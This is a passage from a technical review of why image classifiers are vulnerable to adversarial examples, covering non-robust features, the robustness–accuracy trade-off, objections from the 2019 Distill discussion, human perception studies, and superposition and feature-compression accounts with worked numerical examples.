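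If their account is right, the architectures that learn most from one network's perturbations should also be the easiest to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. As predicted, the architectures that learned more from the images were also fooled more often. However, five architectures is a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 might produce both results.

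### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already constructed a task in which high accuracy makes robustness impossible. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d remaining inputs comes from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

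With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak input alone gives the right label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak input by 0.06 against the label. The mean becomes −0.03y, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 barely changes x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

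Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this. If its accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

The proof depends on the 5% of unaltered inputs in which x₁ is wrong. A classifier that makes 1% errors overall can fail on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak inputs against x₁ in at least four fifths of them. When x₁ is right and the attacker reverses the weak inputs, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class in which x₁ is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak inputs again and gives the wrong label at least four fifths of the time. Under attack, it is right on at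 most a fifth of the 95% of cases where x₁ is right, or 19% of all inputs.

This limit remains even with unlimited training data, unlike the obstacle that Schmidt and colleagues described. Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained on the better-correlated pixels alone, the classifier became more robust without adversarial training but lost some accuracy.

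The theorem offers a reason why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but it doesn't show that photographs impose the same trade-off. In the theorem's task, no classifier can be both robust and more than 99% accurate, whereas human vision suggests that such a classifier may exist for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas says that adversarial training forces a network to ignore information that would help it classify, and that the lost accuracy is "not necessarily a bad thing" if the aim is to recognise images as people do. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also attributes the trade-off to correlations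 that help only under the training conditions, and recommends relying on features that cause the label.

### Objections from the 2019 discussion

The online journal Distill published several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

PGD might have left faint traces of robust features in the images. A perturbation towards "frog" could make a picture slightly greener, for instance, and a network could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A model trained on only these features, using the random-label images, classified 23.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3% reported for that set. With the shifted labels, the same method gave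 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% reported for the shifted-label set is therefore better evidence, although it is the lower figure. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that set partly to rule out such traces.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the original test images correctly. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might have the label "8". A network trained on these labeled pictures classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concluded that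 the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of this.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network learns features from the first, which is their own hypothesis. If the first network had relied on patterns that don't occur in real photographs, the second would have learned those patterns and failed the test. This seems right, but it makes the results of Ilyas and colleagues seem less specific to adversarial examples than they did at first.

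Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made the most serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. His attack looks for a change to the image that fools one network but that ten others still classify correctly. To find it, the attack lowers the sum of the loss for the wrong label on the network under attack and the average loss for the correct label on the other ten. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results for new networks trained on shifted-label images made with each attack.

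| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels on unaltered images | Shifted labels on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not help a new network recognise real photographs. The original effect also depends on the settings. In the PGD row, with its larger L∞ budget, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found.

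Nakkiran added a task whose data have no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand L∞ changes of 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after he trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

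Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said their claim was that useful features would leave networks vulnerable even if every accidental flaw were removed, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the predicted link with transfer, since the perturbations failed to transfer and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

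The formal definition held up less well than the experiments. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that mixing a robust, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that the definition counts as predictive and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because it implies that every data set has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition admits such mixtures but argued that the shifted-label experiment excludes them. In a mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would associate the predictive part with the wrong label. As Goh noted, there was still no precise definition that separates these mixtures from features that are themselves both predictive and fragile.

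### Features that depend on the training method

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a real feature should also be useful to networks trained in other ways. They also tested three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and measured the classifier's accuracy.

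Li and colleagues then used supervised networks to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, following the earlier recipe. For each of four training methods, they divided the accuracy on each version by the accuracy on the original images. On the robust version, this ratio was at least 0.791 for all four methods. On the non-robust version, supervised learning still worked well, but the ratio fell to 0.307 for the worst method. Likewise, images carrying the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning.

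Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The separation wasn't complete, since a simpler attack that pushed the activations as far as possible from their original values lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

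Their requirement is stricter than the one Ilyas and colleagues set. A pattern that helps a supervised network label new photographs is predictive even if a network trained to fill in missing patches does not learn it. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours its training images heavily, which might destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them. But the results count against the idea that any learner can find these patterns in the data. They also mean that the explanation of transfer applies only to networks with similar training.

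Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, to test networks trained on the robust data set. A supervised network kept about 19% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% of the original experiment. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows L2 changes of up to 0.87, a similar network kept about 12%. Networks trained with the three other methods had almost no robustness. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the data are not the only source of the weakness.

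### Whether people respond to the same patterns

If non-robust features are real patterns, human vision might pick them up slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, using an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Each participant saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The budget was 32 brightness steps, four times the usual 8, so the changes were visible.

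Any strong perturbation might lower accuracy by degrading the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed participants images to which they had added the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has almost the same statistics, but it changed the answers of their test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table gives the number of participants who were less accurate on attacked images than on each of the two alternatives.

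| Images | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The perturbation's orientation had a modest effect. Between 63% and 72% of participants did worse with the original perturbation than with the upside-down version, compared with about half expected by chance. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

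In another condition, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attacker's label significantly more than half the time in all three groups, though the bias was significant only for their faster answers. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object in the attacked images.

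These results show that the perturbations carry some information that people can use, but not that people perceive the faint patterns in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The perturbation budget was large, and an attack that has to fool ten networks may favour robust features of the target class. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations disrupted some edges, strengthened others and changed textures, all of which a person can see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes influence people. They stress the contrast with networks, which may confidently call an altered elephant a clock when a person would dismiss the alteration as an artefact of the image.

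Other studies asked people to guess which label a machine would give an adversarial image, rather than to name what the image shows. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people reliably agreed with the machines across many types of image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from the short list of answers on offer and from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues. In five experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement was close to chance. People may share a little of the networks' sensitivity, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that networks share it with one another.

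### What explanations in human concepts leave out

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if training changes what the network relies on. For example, a network might label a photograph "dog" partly because of the ears and partly because of a faint pattern in the fur that no person notices. A faithful explanation would have to include the pattern, which means little to the reader, but leaving it out would omit part of the reason for the label. They also warn that methods designed to make explanations look natural can hide the patterns the network uses.

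Under some definitions of interpretability, a network that uses patterns with no counterpart in human recognition cannot be completely interpretable, however carefully anyone studies it. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, call a model completely human-interpretable only if each of its intermediate results closely matches a step in some human way of recognising the same input. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also accepts that some patterns are useful for prediction even though people can't recognise them.

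The argument needs only the premise that networks use some predictive signals people don't perceive. The shifted-label result supports this premise, and neither Goh's test nor Nakkiran's counterexamples overturn it. Evidence that doesn't involve attacks also supports it. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues made networks less accurate by filtering fine detail out of images, and Engstrom and colleagues cite a demonstration that networks can learn to classify from fine detail alone. The argument applies equally to a linear classifier, so it doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks.

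How much an explanation would leave out is far less certain. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images in which PGD had strengthened the non-robust features. The networks' accuracies show that these features help with real photographs, but they don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when it can also use ears and tails. If Li and colleagues are right, what the explanation leaves out will also depend on the training method, so a vocabulary worked out for one network may not suit another. An explanation of Nakkiran's examples would not leave out any pattern in the data, because their cause is a quirk of one particular network.

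People can also describe many things they can't perceive. Nobody could see the average of the 10,000 weak inputs in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but "it takes the average" is a complete and understandable account of the classifier. Someone judging a saliency map by eye, or listing familiar objects and parts, would miss such a signal. A mechanistic account could include it if researchers measured the signal instead of looking for something they recognised. The argument therefore limits explanations in everyday visual concepts more than it limits interpretability as a whole.

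Reliance on non-robust features would still make networks both vulnerable to adversarial examples and, in one way, hard for people to interpret. Robust training should therefore make networks easier to explain, and Tsipras and colleagues did find that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. But this explanation places the cause largely in the data, while Gorton and Lewis look for it in the way a network stores its features.

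## How features that share dimensions can be exploited

A layer of a neural network may encode more properties of an image than it has dimensions. Their encodings then overlap, so a later layer that reads one property also picks up traces of the others, and an attacker can make those traces add up. Researchers also use this overlap to explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, which makes it the leading candidate for a common cause of that difficulty and adversarial examples.

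### Features as directions

Ilyas and colleagues called any function of the input a feature. Interpretability researchers usually mean something inside the network. A represented feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's snout", that the network encodes as a direction in its activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are

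h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Most strengths are zero for any one image. To read feature j, a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, using the entries of vⱼ as weights. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference, a false reading caused by other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. Each overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is zero when they are at right angles.

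A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If it encodes more than m features, which is called superposition, some of them must interfere. Stevinson and colleagues point out that superposition is common at the output of a network. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer with 512 dimensions.

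The theory of superposition requires only that some features be single directions. Others can have a different structure, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

### An absent feature that reads as present

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and encodes five features, with directions spaced 72° apart like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the layer's activation onto each direction gives readings of 1.00 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A later layer can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative values with zero, which leaves only feature 1.

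Suppose that feature 1 is absent and its neighbours, features 2 and 5, are both active at 0.5. Feature 1's reading is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.31. Features 2 and 5 partly cancel each other because they are 144° apart, so each has a reading of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.10. The absent feature's reading is about three times as high as that of each feature that is present. If both neighbours are active at full strength, the readings rise to 0.62 and 0.19, and only the absent feature is left after the subtraction.

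The activations are exactly those that feature 1 would produce alone at a strength of 0.31, so a better way of reading the layer would not help. On ordinary inputs, treating them as feature 1 is usually correct. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, then inputs with only feature 1 are 19 times as common as inputs with only features 2 and 5. But an attacker can choose the rare combination. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition* (Wilkinson and Anley) likewise reports that feature combinations outside the training data can interfere constructively towards a target feature.

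Real layers have many more dimensions, so each overlap is smaller, but there are more of them to exploit. Suppose a layer with 500 dimensions encodes 10,000 features in random directions. Two features typically overlap by about 0.045, positive or negative. When ten other features are active at strength 1, their contributions mostly cancel and the interference is around 0.14. An attacker who could change all 10,000 features by just 0.01, each in the direction that raises the target's reading, would add about 3.6 to it. This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, with features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis add that false readings in one layer can lead to more false readings in the next.

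### Why networks pack features together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. Each input is a list x of n feature strengths. Every strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

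Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b contains one adjustable constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

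The training loss explains the difference. For features of equal importance, the loss of the version without ReLU behaves like

Σ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first part falls when the network stores another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. Without ReLU, the cost of overlap always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With ReLU, and with a single feature active at full strength, the second part becomes Σ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Opposed directions then cost nothing, and a slightly negative bⱼ also removes small positive overlaps. Interference does more damage when several features are active together, which is rare if they are sparse.

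### Why superposition makes neurons hard to read

Each neuron is one axis of the activation space. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues showed this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was active at least half the time, but the network assigned every feature to a pair of neurons when each was active at most 4% of the time. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if no two features share a pair, each neuron responds to four features.

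Interference also makes the connections between layers hard to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe it as a central obstacle to explaining how a network behaves in general, rather than on a single example.

However, a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that features at right angles to each other can also be spread over many neurons, if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. Such a layer would be hard to read one neuron at a time but would have no interference to exploit. Nobody has measured how much of the difficulty of reading trained networks comes from superposition and how much comes from this misalignment.

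### Vulnerability in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues then attacked a set of these toy networks, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the average length of an input. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. So the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used the most harmful one.

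As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features stored per dimension. More training data would not remove this weakness, since superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. By contrast, enough data did make a classifier robust in the task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed.

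Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Their experiment differs from an attack on an image classifier in two important ways. The attacker in their experiment changes the features directly, while a real attacker can change them only through pixels. Their network also reconstructs its input instead of labeling it, so there is no correct label that has to stay the same when the input changes.

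### A classification task with overlapping classes

The artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues designed does have a correct answer, which they recomputed after every attack. The input contains p numbers as evidence for each of k classes. Most are zero, and the others lie between 0 and 1. The correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total.

The network's linear encoder Wₑ compresses the input x to h = Wₑx, which has m dimensions, and its linear decoder scores each class c as w_c · h. When m is smaller than k, the class directions w_c can't all be at right angles to each other. The trained networks were still more than 95% accurate. In each one, the encoder mapped the evidence for a class to roughly the same direction that the decoder used to score that class.

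To turn an input of class s into one that the network labels t, an attacker has to raise the margin (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, and so changes the margin by

(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ = δ · g, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches this limit when they point the same way. The best perturbation of length ε is therefore g scaled to that length. Its entries for class c are approximately w_c · (w_t − w_s), so they depend on how much the direction of class c overlaps with the directions of the source and target classes.

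If all class directions are at right angles to each other, the only non-zero entries of g are those for s and t. The attack removes evidence for s and adds evidence for t. By the time the network changes its answer, t actually has the larger total, so the correct label has changed too and the input isn't an adversarial example.

When class directions overlap, the attacker can also exploit classes other than the source and target. Suppose five classes have the pentagon's directions, with one number of evidence each, and the attacker wants to change class 1 to class 2. The entries of g for classes 1 to 5 are −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12, so the largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target. If the input has evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others, the attacker can lower class 1 to 0.78 and raise class 2 to 0.22 and class 3 to 0.36. Class 1 then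 scores 0.56 and class 2 scores 0.57. The network classifies the input as class 2, although class 1 still has more than twice as much evidence as any other class.

### Tests on the synthetic task

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found on trained networks. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about zero for random perturbations. Adding a ReLU after the decoder made almost no difference to the two larger networks.

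The close match is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a linear network, a gradient attack moves along g to raise the margin whether or not the classes overlap, so PGD would follow the formula even without superposition. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the weakness.

Experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative. When m equaled k, the network learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. The researchers also varied the number of classes at two fixed widths. The table gives robust accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2.

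| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy is below 100% in the networks with one class per dimension, even though no attack on them counted as a success. This is probably because robust accuracy counts any answer that differs from the original label as an error, including the network's ordinary mistakes and cases where the attack changed the correct label.

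Robust accuracy fell steeply as more classes shared each dimension, but overlap may not explain the whole drop. With more classes, the two largest totals also tend to be closer together, so a smaller change can reverse their order in any network. Shi and colleagues raise a related concern about the networks without compression, which have more dimensions per class as well as less overlap. No experiment could remove the overlap while keeping the same width and number of classes, because m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other.

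Even so, the task shows that superposition can create adversarial examples. A network with enough dimensions applies the rule for the correct label robustly, so the weakness comes from compression inside the network, not from non-robust features in the data.

### How data could produce transfer

The formula also suggests when a perturbation will transfer. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged. If Q is the rotation, the best perturbation becomes (QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s), which equals the original g because QᵀQ is the identity. Two networks with different weights can therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations if their features have the same arrangement.

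Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data determine this arrangement. They trained ten networks from different starting weights on each of three versions of the task. They then took pairs of these networks and attacked one network in each pair with perturbations computed on the other.

| Evidence for different classes | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Classes paired, so that partners appear together | 33% |
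| Classes in a ring, so that neighbours often appear together | 98% |

Independent data don't favor any order of classes, so the order varies between training runs. With the ring, the correlations in the data fix the order, and almost every run learns the same arrangement. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between different networks' patterns of overlap was 0.18 with independent data and 0.92 with the ring.

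This adds a condition to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer. The networks trained on independent data all used the same evidence for the same classes, but their perturbations rarely transferred. For perturbations to transfer in this task, networks need to share the arrangement of their features as well as the features.

### Attacks on image classifiers

For photographs, nobody knows all the features in a network's middle layers, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last step, where the class directions are the weights. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and repeatedly combines information between them. They inserted a bottleneck layer with m dimensions before the class scores and trained the network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. According to the paper's main text, the results for a fourth dataset, STL-10, also came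 from a vision transformer, but the appendix specifies a ResNet-50, chosen because STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled images.

For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the original image to estimate how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score. They compared these estimates with the overlaps w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depend only on the final weights. They left out the source and target classes, since any successful attack affects those predictably. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

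The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
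| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the bottleneck widened to one dimension per class, the correlation also fell on the other data sets, from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10, from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet. A ResNet-50 kept at least 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every width, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33, so low accuracy in the narrowest networks doesn't explain the trend.

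However, part of the trend may come from the measurement. Any successful attack has to shift the bottleneck's activations so that the target's score rises relative to the source's. A random shift that does this has an average cosine with the predicted direction of 0.64 in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. The narrowest networks would therefore probably show a fairly high correlation even if attacks had no special connection with interference.

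Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck. They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training and tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. With the strongest weight decay, six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation was 0.79. With the weakest, which the bottleneck experiments also used, it took 29 dimensions and the correlation was only 0.14, so interference between classes predicts very little of an attack's structure in that network.

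### Predicting an attack and explaining the weakness

The last column of the CIFAR-10 table is the main difficulty for superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap by four fifths, to 0.12, which is close to the 0.11 for ten directions spread as far apart as possible. But accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and as a share of accuracy on unaltered images, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Reducing the overlap made almost no difference here, although removing it eliminated adversarial examples in the synthetic task.

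Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. This is a reasonable argument against a lack of capacity as the cause, but it counts equally against overlap between classes in the last layer. The interference that matters might occur in earlier layers, where features are unlabelled and much harder to identify. In that case, the measurements at the last layer don't test the interference explanation directly.

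The correlations therefore describe which other classes an attack disturbs, and they do this well when the bottleneck is narrow. They don't explain why such a small change to the pixels can move the activations far enough to change the answer, because that depends on every layer before the bottleneck.

The evidence on transfer has a similar gap, because Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer rates only in the synthetic task. Image classifiers trained from different starting weights developed similar patterns of overlap, with "cat" closer to "dog", for instance. But networks that had first been trained on millions of photographs reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that differed between runs, so similar class directions in the last layer couldn't explain transfer between networks like these.

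Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. That may be superposition in networks with few dimensions and something else in others, so they don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues supports this caution, because it was almost completely vulnerable even though it computes a single score and so has no features that share dimensions.

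If superposition is the common cause of adversarial vulnerability and poor interpretability, it must also make these networks hard to interpret, and these experiments don't test that. The overlapping directions belong to classes such as "truck" and "ship", whose meaning is known from the start. In the synthetic task, a short formula describes the whole network and predicts the attacks against it, but the network is still vulnerable. Understanding the network does suggest a repair, adding dimensions, but this didn't work in the last layer of the vision transformers.

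### The feature-compression account

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), Gao, Lu and colleagues also blame compression, but of a different kind. They argue that a network bases its decision on only a small part of the difference between two classes, so an attacker need only change that part. *Trust but Verify* (2019) had proposed the general idea, noting that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores.

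In one theorem, each input is a sum of d random vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The vectors have a typical length of √d, and the correct label is the last vector's sign. Reversing that sign means changing the input by twice the last vector's length, or about 45 when d = 500. Inputs from different classes are always at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest possible input can tolerate large perturbations.

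A linear network whose outputs match the labels exactly can't do this. Because the other d − 1 signs vary freely, the network has to ignore their directions and can use only the part of the last direction that is perpendicular to all of them. That part is typically about 1 long, however large d is. A perturbation of roughly this size is enough to change the answer, so the network is less robust than the nearest-input classifier by a factor of about √d.

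Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on linear networks with d = 12. Across 18 training runs, the perturbation needed to change the answer averaged 0.36 of the length of the last direction, compared with a predicted 0.33. They extended the argument to non-linear networks using the angle θ between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest input of another class. If the gradient has roughly the same size throughout, an attack needs only about cos θ of the distance to that input. Boundary tilting involves a similar cosine.

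In the theorem's task, the input has d features and d dimensions, so the features aren't in superposition. The network reads the last feature without interference, but to do so it has to discard part of the difference between the classes, which makes it fragile. Adding hidden units doesn't help, since the theorem holds for any hidden width of at least d, and the test networks had 3,000 hidden units for 12 inputs. If overlap is the problem, the network needs more dimensions or fewer features, but if Gao and colleagues are right, it needs to use more of the difference between the classes, even if that makes its readings less exact.

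## Whether robust training reduces superposition

If overlapping features make networks vulnerable, training a network to withstand attacks should reduce the overlap and make its neurons easier to interpret. Researchers can use this prediction to test the common-cause reading on real networks, where they can't yet adjust superposition directly.

Neither outcome would settle whether superposition causes adversarial examples. Robust training changes many things at once, so superposition could fall as a side effect. A network might also become robust without reducing superposition, for example by making its early layers less sensitive to small pixel changes.

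### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

Measuring superposition exactly would require a list of the features a layer represents. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can read back accurately, divided by the number of dimensions. Even when the features are known, the result depends on the decoder. Suppose a layer with one dimension stores two features as opposite directions, giving an activation of f₁ − f₂, and each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A decoder that reads positive activations as feature 1 and negative ones as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present. It recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half. If reading a feature accurately means recovering at least 90% of its variance, the packing degree is 2 with the first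 decoder and 0 with any linear one.

In a trained image classifier, nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on the activations of one layer. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The list z is usually much longer than h, and researchers call its entries latents. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ is a constant c plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training minimises

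‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

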